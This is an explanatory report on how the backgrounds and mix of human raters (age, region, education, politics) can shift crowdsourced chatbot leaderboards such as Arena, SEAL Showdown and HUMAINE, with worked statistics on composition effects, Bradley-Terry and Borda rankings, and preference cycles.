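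| Age | 18 to 34: 58.2%, 35 to 54: 34.4%, 55 and over: 7.4% |
| Continent | Africa 8.6%, Asia 32.3%, Europe 20.4%, North America 25.0%, Oceania 2.1%, South America 11.6% |

Of these voters, 88.6% have a college degree and 56.6% have an advanced or professional degree, and their median age is 31. No country's adult population matches this profile. Asia's share of voters is not large for a region with more than half of the world's people.

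Verification prevents one person from posing as several, but it doesn't affect who joins. Scale's business probably explains part of the result. The company sells data labelled by people, often specialists, and holds their résumés. Scale Labs identified users' professions by taking the latest job title from each résumé and having an AI model sort the titles into 12 groups. People who have given their résumés to a data-labelling company are not typical of the public, and neither are people who read AI leaderboards.

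Scale AI at least knows how the voting is spread among its users. About 60% have taken part in three battles or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total, so a handful of enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking. The site offers users a battle while they are chatting, and they can decline before seeing either answer. Because they don't have to seek out a battle, this removes one step of self-selection, but the others remain. HUMAINE goes further by recruiting its raters.

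Showdown's records also provide a rough test of outsiders' methods for guessing who votes on Arena. English accounts for 64.8% of the language figures, but North America, Europe and Oceania together have 47.5% of the users. Even if everyone in those regions wrote only in English, a good deal of the English would still have to come from elsewhere, unless users there wrote far more prompts than everyone else.

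Topics are also a poor guide to users' education. More than half of Showdown's users hold an advanced or professional degree, but coding makes up just 12.4% of prompts and reasoning tasks another 4.0%. Most of the rest are everyday questions, small talk and writing. Scale AI rates the majority of prompts as answerable with a high-school or undergraduate education.

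## How can the mix of raters change which model ranks first?

The mix of raters distorts a result only when groups that cast too large a share of the votes prefer different models from groups that cast too small a share. Arena's voters probably differ from chatbot users as a whole, but if programmers and retired teachers preferred the same models equally often, it wouldn't matter that programmers cast more of the votes.

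### When the make-up of the crowd decides the winner

Suppose two groups of raters compare models A and B. A wins 60% of the votes in group 1 and 30% in group 2. A's overall win rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by each group's share of the votes.

If group 1 casts 70% of the votes, A wins 51% of the battles (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%) and leads by about 7 points on the Elo scale. If the votes are instead weighted to represent a country where group 1 is only 40% of the population, A wins 42% and trails by about 56 points, even though each rater's preferences are the same.

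This is a composition effect: the result depends on which groups vote and how often, even though each group's preferences stay the same. For any number of groups,

error = sum over groups of (vote share − target share) × group's win rate

With two groups, the error simplifies to the excess share of one group times the difference between the model's win rates in the two groups. In the example, that is 30% of 30 percentage points, or 9 points, the gap between 51% and 42%. The error is zero if either factor is zero, and small if both are modest. If a group has 10 percentage points too many of the votes, and the model's win rate in that group differs by 10 points from its win rate among everyone else, the total shifts by one point.

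Even one percentage point in win rate can matter on a crowded leaderboard, because it equals about 7 Elo points when two models are nearly evenly matched. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth on Arena on 4 May 2026. That is about one model per point, so a 7-point error could move a model several places.

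Changing the mix of raters can reverse the order of two models only if one group prefers model A and the other prefers model B. If group 1 preferred A by 60 to 40 and group 2 by 55 to 45, A would beat B whatever the mix. But A's lead would shrink from 60 rating points to 49 as group 1's share fell from 70% to 40%, and a third model might overtake A.

The formula also needs a target population. A hospital choosing a chatbot for nurses and a government choosing one for all its citizens have different targets, so a ranking from the same votes could be right for one and wrong for the other. HUMAINE, Prolific's arena, uses a census to set its target. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE's ranking model, which starts with each chatbot's general strength and adds adjustments for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups, which the standard formula lacks. It then weights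 the groups to match the census. Because the model only adds the three adjustments together, it would miss a preference found only among, say, older conservatives.

### Different prompts or different judgement?

A rater's background can affect the vote in two ways. One is through the prompts the rater writes. Suppose everyone agrees that model A is better than model B at coding, where it wins 70% of battles, and worse at everything else, where it wins 40%. If half of group 1's prompts are about code, A wins 55% of that group's battles. If 10% of group 2's prompts are about code, A wins 43% of that group's battles. Members of both groups would vote alike on the same prompt, but the groups seem to disagree about the models because they write different mixes of prompts.

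The other is through judgement, as when two people read the same pair of emails to a landlord and choose differently.

An arena's logs mix these two effects, because raters judge answers to their own prompts. In the first example, A won 60% of group 1's battles and 30% of group 2's. The table shows two possible explanations for this difference.

| Prompts written by | Answers judged by | In the arena's logs? | A's win rate if prompts explain the gap | A's win rate if judgement explains it |
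|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | No | 60% | 30% |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | No | 30% | 60% |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | Yes | 30% | 30% |

Both explanations fit the recorded votes. Distinguishing between them would require the votes in the middle rows, which an arena never collects. Language adds another complication because models usually answer Spanish prompts in Spanish. A model may lose among Spanish speakers because their tastes differ from other raters' or because it writes poor Spanish.

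We don't need to know which explanation is right to correct the overall result for a population that will ask its own questions, but we do need to know it to give advice. If prompts explain the gap, a programmer in group 2 should look at the coding ranking. If judgement explains it, rankings by topic won't help.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that raters' backgrounds could affect its rankings through the topics they choose. In the study, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with 21 models about topics they chose themselves. The paper suggests, for example, that men might ask more about aliens and GPT-4 might know little about extraterrestrials. The results support both the link between background and topic and the link between topic and ranking. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and about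 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Topics also affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

Kirk and colleagues also compared people who had asked the same thing. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists, for example, and people's preferences still differed. This shows that individuals judge differently, but 14 people are too few to show that religion was the reason, and they may not have seen the same answers.

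A better way to isolate judgement is to show everyone the same material. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) chose 60 everyday prompts and prepared four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values (for example, religious and secular), one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw a random 20 of the prompts. Preferences varied widely within every country, and since nobody had chosen their own prompts, the variation must have come mainly from judgement.

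We can't infer from that how much judgement matters in an arena, because the researchers designed the answers to express different values. When they gave the same prompts to 21 models, the English answers were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression. The range of values in those answers covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores. If both answers in a battle express similar values, someone who prefers different ones can't vote for them. Groups with different tastes may therefore produce similar win rates because the models' answers express such similar values.

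*GRASP* (2023) analysed DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 American raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) compared American and Indian raters on shared conversations and found that the Americans agreed more with each other than with the Indian raters. Women's ratings also differed significantly from men's. Differences in prompts cannot explain these results, but the raters were judging safety rather than choosing the better of two answers. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that its 1,340 conversations could be considered few.

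None of these studies covers an arena or provides the data for the middle rows of the table. To get that data, researchers would have to collect prompts from each group and have both groups judge the answers.

### When preferences form a circle

Groups can also disagree in ways that a single score per model can't represent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with three models and two language groups. In the table below, each figure is the first model's win rate, and the last column pools the groups, with 40% of the votes in English.

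| Pair | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 v Model 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 v Model 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 v Model 3 | 80% | 20% | 44% |

The English speakers consistently rank the models 1, 2, 3. The Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle: they prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 3 to Model 1. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the Spanish votes alone would give all three the same score.

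A Bradley-Terry leaderboard based on the pooled votes would put Model 1 first and Model 3 last, 114 points apart (assuming each pair meets equally often). That gap implies that Model 1 would win 66% of its battles against Model 3, but it wins only 44%. Model 1 would beat both rivals if English speakers cast slightly more than half of the votes, but if they cast slightly less than half, each model would beat one rival and lose to the other. The Bradley-Terry order is 1, 2, 3 in both cases, so the leaderboard wouldn't show the change.

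*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives the exact condition for one score per option to fit the data. Each option must have a positive score, and the odds in every pair must equal the ratio of the two scores. Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. Spanish speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2 and Model 2 to Model 3, each by 4 to 1, so under this condition they would prefer Model 1 to Model 3 by 16 to 1. Instead, they prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by 4 to 1.

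Pooling votes from different groups can violate this condition even when each group meets it. Suppose half of the raters prefer A to B and B to C by 9 to 1, and therefore A to C by 81 to 1, while the other half choose at random. Together they choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 74% of the time. To meet the condition, the last figure would have to be 84%.

Group preferences can form a circle even when each rater's ranking is consistent. If one third of raters rank the models 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third 2, 3, 1 and the rest 3, 1, 2, then two-thirds prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3 and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that this is an old result in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

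The circle in the Spanish example is stronger than consistent raters could produce. A consistent rater can hold at most two of the three preferences, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 240%. Some of these Spanish speakers would need circular preferences of their own. The example illustrates the arithmetic, but real circles are likely to be weaker.

Evidence from Arena suggests that models can mostly be ranked in a single order, without circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a circle among three weak models in early data, but GPT-4 beat every other model selected for the analysis. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. It found that formulas that allow for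 circles were hardly any better than those that don't at predicting votes they hadn't been fitted to.

Bakshi and colleagues found that a single score per model fails to predict votes accurately between closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Such models differ in only a few details, which may make the better one easier to pick out. Differences between raters could also produce this pattern, and the Arena data can't separate the two explanations. Correcting for the pattern barely changed the leaderboard order.

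Raters can disagree even when circles are rare. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary populations ranking six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups have ten different rankings, and everyone puts f fourth. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pair 60–40, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same, from a down to f. If users try only the top three models in that ranking, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of the first will find only the three they like least.

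### Why the winner of every matchup may not come first

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a single score measures when it can't represent everyone's preferences. The paper covers data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who made it. It studies the preference models that developers use to train chatbots, which rely on the same Bradley-Terry formula. It proves that, with unlimited votes and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count.

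An option's Borda count is its average win rate against the others. In an election where voters rank all the candidates, this is equivalent to giving each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If all pairs meet equally often, a model with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank models in the same order as their total wins, and therefore their Borda counts.

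Arena's weighting of pairs brings it close to the equal-pairs condition, but its ranking isn't exactly a Borda count because of style control and the other extra terms.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three models C, A, B and the other 40% rank them A, B, C.

| Model | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |
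| C | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

C beats each rival by 60 to 40, which makes it a Condorcet winner in social choice theory. But A has a higher average win rate because it always beats B. With the same number of battles between each pair, the Bradley-Terry scores put A 53 points above C and predict that A would win 58% of their battles, although it wins only 40%. If B left the arena, C would rank first. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) shows that Elo ratings can also fail to put a Condorcet winner first.

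C should not necessarily rank first, because 40% of raters put it last and nobody puts A last. A company choosing one chatbot for all its staff might well prefer A. But ranking A above C is misleading, because readers will assume that most people prefer A.

This conflict doesn't seem to have affected first place in recent public data from Arena. Khalaf and colleagues applied a voting rule under which a single model wins only if it beats or ties every rival, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won. That model also had the highest Bradley-Terry score in LMArena's sample results from mid-2025. First place may be less secure when the leading models' scores are closer.

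Borda counts also ignore how much a rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2 per user, but answers that include it would lose four out of five votes.

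### Does a large crowd cancel out bias?

Arenas collect so many votes that some individual quirks cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank options by their average value to raters if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. Careless clicks meet these conditions fairly well, but a shared liking for warm answers violates them because it helps the same models in every battle.

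More votes can make the result more misleading. In the first example, A won 51% of the votes cast but would have won 42% in the target population. With 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 61%, which includes 42%, but with 10,000 votes it would narrow to between 50% and 52% and no longer include it.

Kirk and colleagues used ratings from their representative American and British samples to test how a group's size and makeup affect its choice of model. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people, took the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. Larger groups chose better. But in the American data, 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. A group of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative group did, but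 worse for people who weren't white.

It is hard to tell from votes alone whether raters fall into groups with conflicting preferences. Moondra and colleagues paired votes for one model over another with votes the other way, and found that 72% of the decisive votes in public Arena data cancelled out. They attribute this to such groups, especially language groups. But a crowd without them could produce the same figure. If the better model in each pair won 64% of the time, the 36% of votes against it would cancel an equal number for it, making 72% in total. Their comparison of rankings within languages is more relevant evidence, but their data don't identify the voters.

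Repeated votes from the same people would help, because even an unlimited number of users may not reveal which model has the highest average value if each user votes only once (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Aiyer and Shao prove that each halving of the smallest gap between models adds only a roughly fixed number to the repeat votes needed. However, each person would have to compare the same two models on the same task several times, with each vote independent of the last. Arena's users averaged fewer than three votes each in the data from January 2024, and few visitors would want to repeat a comparison they had just made.

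An easier method, which HUMAINE uses, is to ask raters about their backgrounds and compare the groups. This reveals only differences in preference between the groups surveyed. For example, a survey of age, ethnicity and politics would miss a split between people who want warm emails and people who want brisk ones if both preferences were equally common in every group.

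## Which recorded backgrounds shift rankings, and by how much?

Age shifts rankings more than any other background compared in HUMAINE, the arena that recruits and pays its raters. Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow of Prolific, which runs the arena, report in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Other studies that recorded raters' ages found little or no effect, but they asked different questions of different people.

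### How HUMAINE collects votes

Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour. It set out to fill 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the United States and five in Britain. Everyone belonged to more than one group and could take part once for each, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part three times.

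Participants chose their own topic and chatted with two of 28 anonymous models, sending each message to both. They had to complete three turns before voting. The median conversation had six turns, and the task took about 15 minutes. An AI model checked for low effort, such as one-word messages, and Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

Participants then answered five questions about the two models, choosing A, B or a tie for each. Four covered task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was about which model was better overall. Prolific chose the four qualities after a pilot in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 scales. Many of the scales measured much the same thing, since people who rated a model highly on one usually rated it highly on the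 others.

The study collected 119,890 answers, five per battle. That makes about 24,000 battles, or roughly one per participant, so no enthusiast could dominate the result. The conversations were less technical than Arena's. An AI model later classified 71.5% of them as seeking information, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.4% as technical assistance. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%.

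### A ranking model with terms for the rater

HUMAINE's formula gives each model a baseline skill, θ (theta), and then raises or lowers it according to the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If u is the sum of a model's three adjustments for a particular rater, model A's advantage over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Dividing by √3 stops the three adjustments together from outweighing what one alone would contribute. The advantage η (eta) then gives the probability of each outcome:

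P(A wins) = exp(η) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = exp(−η) / Z

Here Z is exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν, which makes the three probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose Ash's baseline is 0.10 higher than Birch's. For a rater whose adjustments are all zero, Ash should win 55% of the votes that aren't ties. Now suppose the adjustments for raters over 55 lower Ash's skill by 0.15 and raise Birch's by 0.10. For them η is 0.10 − 0.25/√3, or about −0.04, so Ash should win only 48% and rank below Birch.

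The term ν (nu) sets how common ties are. When two models are equally strong, η is zero, so the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of about 0.22 gives 10% ties, the rate HUMAINE found for the overall winner, and a ν of about 3.7 gives 65%, the rate it found for trust, ethics and safety. Each of the five questions has its own ν because people find some qualities much harder to compare than others. Ties also become less likely as the gap in strength between the models grows, so a tie is evidence that two models are close. With ν at 0.22, the chance of a tie drops to about 7% when one model wins 88% of the decisive votes.

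With 22 groups and 28 models, the formula has hundreds of adjustments to estimate, and many could be noise. Prolific limits this with partial pooling. It starts by assuming that adjustments are small, equivalent to roughly 15 points on the Elo scale, and allows larger age adjustments only if votes differ consistently between age groups. It does the same for ethnicity and politics. Finally, it uses the census weights to average each model's adjustments.

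### What changed with age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and DeepSeek V3 came second. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was next in a close group with Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

In both countries, Magistral Medium did best among young raters and worse the older the raters were. The table also shows how often raters of different ages declared a tie.

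| Result | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium's rank, United States | 1st | 5th |
| Magistral Medium's rank, Britain | 2nd | 10th |
| Ties on the overall winner | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| Ties on task performance and reasoning | 32% | 39% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the other way and ranked first among older raters in both countries. A different model ranked first among younger American raters.

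An average shift of 2.8 places is moderate for a list of 28 models, since random rankings by each age group would produce an average shift of about nine. The age groups therefore agreed on most of the order, and Gemini kept its overall lead despite their differences. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which describes an earlier version with 27 models, reports that group differences were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings".

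The rise in ties, about three more in every 100 battles, is a separate finding because a rater who declares a tie isn't voting for a different model. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow suggest that older people find it harder to tell models apart on practical usefulness, perhaps because they expect different things of AI. Every age group declared ties on communication style at about the same rate, between 17% and 20%, which counts against the idea that older raters were simply less willing to choose.

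The 65% tie rate on trust, ethics and safety probably reflects the question more than the raters. Someone who has just compared two lentil soup recipes has little reason to think either model less ethical. Prolific also suggests that the leading models may be similarly safe, and the votes aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some models' ranks changed as much with the question asked as with the choice of raters. Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly the conversation went but 12th for trust, ethics and safety, a bigger drop than it had across raters' age groups in either country. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication style.

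### Could small groups and close scores explain it?

Some of the average shift of 2.8 places must be due to chance. Prolific reports between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of the 22 groups. Spread over 378 possible pairs of models, that is only five to seven comparisons per pair, or about 130 to 190 per model. A win rate based on so few comparisons has a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points, or about 50 Elo points. Partial pooling reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, and the researchers give no margin of error for the average shift.

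Ranks also exaggerate small differences when models are closely matched. Suppose ten models are spaced three points apart. A gain of nine points would lift one of them three places, but its chance of beating an opponent that had been its equal would rise only from 50% to 51.3%. The difference in win rates between age groups would be more informative than the difference in ranks.

Still, noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect of age. The ethnic and political groups were about as small as the age groups, so chance should have shifted their rankings about as much, but they shifted roughly half as much. Partial pooling complicates this comparison because it shrinks adjustments most where it finds no consistent pattern, but it would also have shrunk the age adjustments if they had been mostly noise. Magistral Medium's fall and Gemini's rise also appeared in both countries, among different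 people, though the researchers picked those two examples after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence a little. Prolific's *Product Updates* reports that age remained the largest source of disagreement after newer models joined the arena and Gemini 3 Pro took first place.

The difference between 1.5 places for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity is too small to interpret. In the earlier version of the study, Prolific described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups, the opposite order.

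Khalaf and colleagues, who don't work for Prolific, reused a larger release of the HUMAINE votes and looked for preference reversals, where one group prefers model A to model B and another prefers B to A. They found many between ethnic groups and between political groups, but didn't analyse age. After they narrowed the data to 15 models, the smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes for 105 pairs, or about 13 per pair. If a group really prefers A by 55 to 45, B will still win a majority of 13 votes more than a third of the time, so many of the reversals could be due to chance.

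The researchers used tie rates to test HUMAINE's assumption that the adjustments can simply be added together. Although combinations of age and ethnicity accounted for 41% of the differences in tie rates between American subgroups, the largest departure from the additive prediction was only 2 percentage points. Chance alone typically shifts the tie rate by more than that in the smallest of these subgroups, which had 170 people.

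The largest departure in Britain was 8.5 points, but some British subgroups were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, had only 26 observations, and chance would typically move the tie rate in a group that size by about 6 points. So this test is inconclusive about the additive assumption. It also doesn't show whether combinations of backgrounds affect which model people prefer, since it covered only ties.

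### Is it really age?

Even a real difference between age groups may not be caused by age. Older participants may have chosen different topics from younger ones, as they did in the PRISM study, and that alone could have raised Gemini's rank among them. HUMAINE's ranking formula does not account for topic. Prolific has classified the conversations by topic, so it could compare age groups within each topic, and it says it plans to study how topics interact with demographics.

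Experience with chatbots may also explain the age gap. People who rarely use them may be impressed by any fluent answer and see less difference between two good ones, which would fit the rise in ties. If so, the gap should narrow as older people become regular users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's growth spread across age groups in the first quarter of 2026. HUMAINE's published results cover models from around mid-2025.

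Education could also matter, because generations differ in how many people went to university. HUMAINE did not record education, so its age adjustments may include some of its effect. The ranking formula also does not control for style. If younger raters like short answers and Magistral Medium tends to write them, the ranking would show only that younger raters like Magistral Medium. That would be a real difference in taste, but developers and readers would want to know that length was the reason.

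Prolific's older participants may also not be typical of older people. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative American one. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members' attitudes to AI differed substantially. The study measured attitudes rather than chatbot votes, but a similar problem could affect HUMAINE. A 65-year-old who does paid studies online is probably more comfortable with computers than many people of the same age. Giving older participants the right share of the sample doesn't make them resemble older people who never signed up, so the true gap between young and old could be larger than HUMAINE found.

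Prolific, which employs the researchers, has an interest in the result. It sells access to participants whose backgrounds it knows, and that service is worth more if background affects what people prefer. It now tells customers that it is applying what it learned from HUMAINE to their AI evaluations. This interest is no reason to dismiss the finding, since Prolific has released the data and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. But emphasising shifts in rank, which look larger than the underlying differences in win rate, suits Prolific's business. An outside team could easily recalculate the age effect from the public votes, which would be more reassuring than another announcement from Prolific.

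### Studies in which background mattered little

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found hardly any connection between age and what people want from a chatbot. They used survey answers from the PRISM study, whose participants had written a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. A researcher coded each answer for the values it mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of respondents, and no other value was mentioned by as many as a quarter. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then used regressions to test whether people's backgrounds predicted which values they asked for.

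Most of the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sixteen regressions produced 57 estimates for particular age bands, of which four were statistically significant at the usual threshold. Chance alone would produce about three, and probably more here, because a preliminary step had already picked out the bands that looked most different.

Other attributes predicted preferences somewhat better. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a kind, supportive chatbot, and education and region had scattered effects. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present all these results as exploratory, meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

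These results don't directly contradict HUMAINE. The respondents wrote down whatever came to mind, in about 40 words on average, rather than choosing between two answers, and people may vote for qualities they would never think to request. The coding was also fairly subjective, and two human coders agreed only moderately. PRISM's 1,500 participants are too few to rule out modest effects. For example, compared with people aged 18 to 24, those over 65 could have been anywhere from 12 points less likely to 18 points more likely to ask for a useful chatbot.

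A second study, *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), did collect votes. It asked 678 volunteers who work in advertising and marketing to compare 16 models' campaign ideas for 100 brands. The volunteers made 11,012 comparisons without seeing the models' names, and gave their age, gender and country. The order of the models did not change significantly with age or gender. Country mattered slightly more. Australian and British raters tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans preferred OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries.

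Age affected votes in HUMAINE, where raters chose their own topics, but not in the study by Bhat and colleagues, where the researchers chose the prompts. This fits the idea that age affects votes mainly through the topics people choose, but there are other possible reasons. Bhat and colleagues' raters all worked in related jobs, which may have given them similar tastes whatever their age. They also judged ideas of fewer than 50 words, which left little room for differences in length, tone or patience to show. And once the researchers had divided 678 people by age, they could have detected only fairly large differences.

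The models in that study were closely matched. The best led the worst by 78 Elo points, which means it would beat it only 61% of the time. A small change in raters' tastes could reorder models this close, but so could chance, so Bhat and colleagues advise caution about rankings for subgroups.

Background seems to matter more for some kinds of question than for others. Advice on a dilemma, for example, leaves more room for values than a request for a slogan does. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) studied people's preferences between AI-written responses to dilemmas and found significant, though not necessarily large, differences between demographic groups. Features of the wording, such as forceful verbs and tentative phrases, helped predict which groups would prefer a response.

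Much disagreement between raters has nothing to do with their backgrounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the reasons people disagreed about AI answers into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as vague requests or the style of the answers. If someone asks for "something about Rome", two raters with the same background may vote differently because one wants a history and the other a weekend itinerary.

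### Why a weak predictor can still move a ranking

A group's average preference can differ from another group's even when group membership says little about any one person. Suppose two groups are the same size and cast the same number of votes, with no ties. The share of the variation in votes that group membership explains is

(half the gap between the groups' win rates)² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the overall win rate. The table applies this to pairs of groups that disagree about which model is better.

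| A's win rate in group 1 | A's win rate in group 2 | Difference between the groups in Elo points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 70 | 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 141 | 4% |
| 70% | 30% | 294 | 16% |

In the first row, the two groups put the models in opposite orders, so their rankings could look very different. Yet guessing a vote from the voter's group would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A study of group averages would therefore correctly report a preference reversal, while a study predicting individual votes would also correctly report that background explains almost nothing.

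The survey results fit this pattern. If half the respondents were men, gender would explain only about 2% of the variation in who asked for a kind, supportive chatbot, even though the gap between men and others was 12 points and just 23% of people asked for one.

A factor that explains little of the variation in votes can still matter to a ranking, because the quality of the models often explains little of it too. In the marketing study, the best model would beat the worst 61% of the time, but knowing which of the two wrote an answer would explain only about 5% of the variation in votes between them. Averaging many votes reveals weak but consistent influences, and age could be one of them.

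How much a background affects the overall ranking depends on how many raters share it. On SEAL Showdown, 58% of raters are under 35, compared with roughly 30% of American adults. If a model's win rate were 10 points higher among under-35s than among everyone else, this imbalance would raise its overall win rate by 2.8 points, or about 20 points on the Elo scale, which could move it up several places.

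For someone choosing a chatbot, the same 10-point gap matters much less. A ranking for people over 55 predicts a 60-year-old's preference slightly better than the general ranking does, but many people that age will prefer a different model. The 60-year-old would probably learn more by trying two or three models on a real task.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining variation reflects lasting differences between individuals, because some of it comes from the prompt, chance variation in a model's responses, and careless clicks. Separating these sources requires several votes from the same person, and HUMAINE has only about one battle per participant. Researchers can use it to estimate how far the average 60-year-old differs from the average 25-year-old, but not whether a given person would vote the same way again.

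## Do raters' political views affect their votes?

Democrats and Republicans disagree about how slanted a chatbot's political answers are, but both rate balanced answers highest. The evidence so far suggests that raters' political views affect how strongly they prefer an answer more often than which answer they prefer. Visitors to Arena also ask so few political questions that even a sharp partisan split over the answers would barely change Arena's overall ranking.

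### What would a proper test look like?

To measure whether raters' political views affect their votes, researchers need to know the raters' politics and have everyone judge the same answers. Arena's votes don't allow this, because the site publishes nothing about its voters' politics and each voter writes their own prompts.

Partisans who compare chatbots in their own accounts may get slightly different answers to the same question. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment with 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Each person asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is small and the analysis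 is preliminary.

The raters also have to say which answer is better. Researchers have often compared chatbots' opinions with opinion polls, but those comparisons don't involve votes. A Republican might disagree with a chatbot's opinions and still prefer its answers.

### How the two parties rate the same answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford ran an experiment in which Americans whose political affiliations were known judged the same set of answers. The researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They then showed people pairs of answers without the models' names and asked how slanted each answer was. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people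 made 18 evaluations each, for a total of 180,126.

Respondents from both parties thought that most models leaned left. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. Respondents found OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second, although xAI promotes them as unbiased.

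One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness" but didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Respondents thought this answer leaned left. A Google model that the researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

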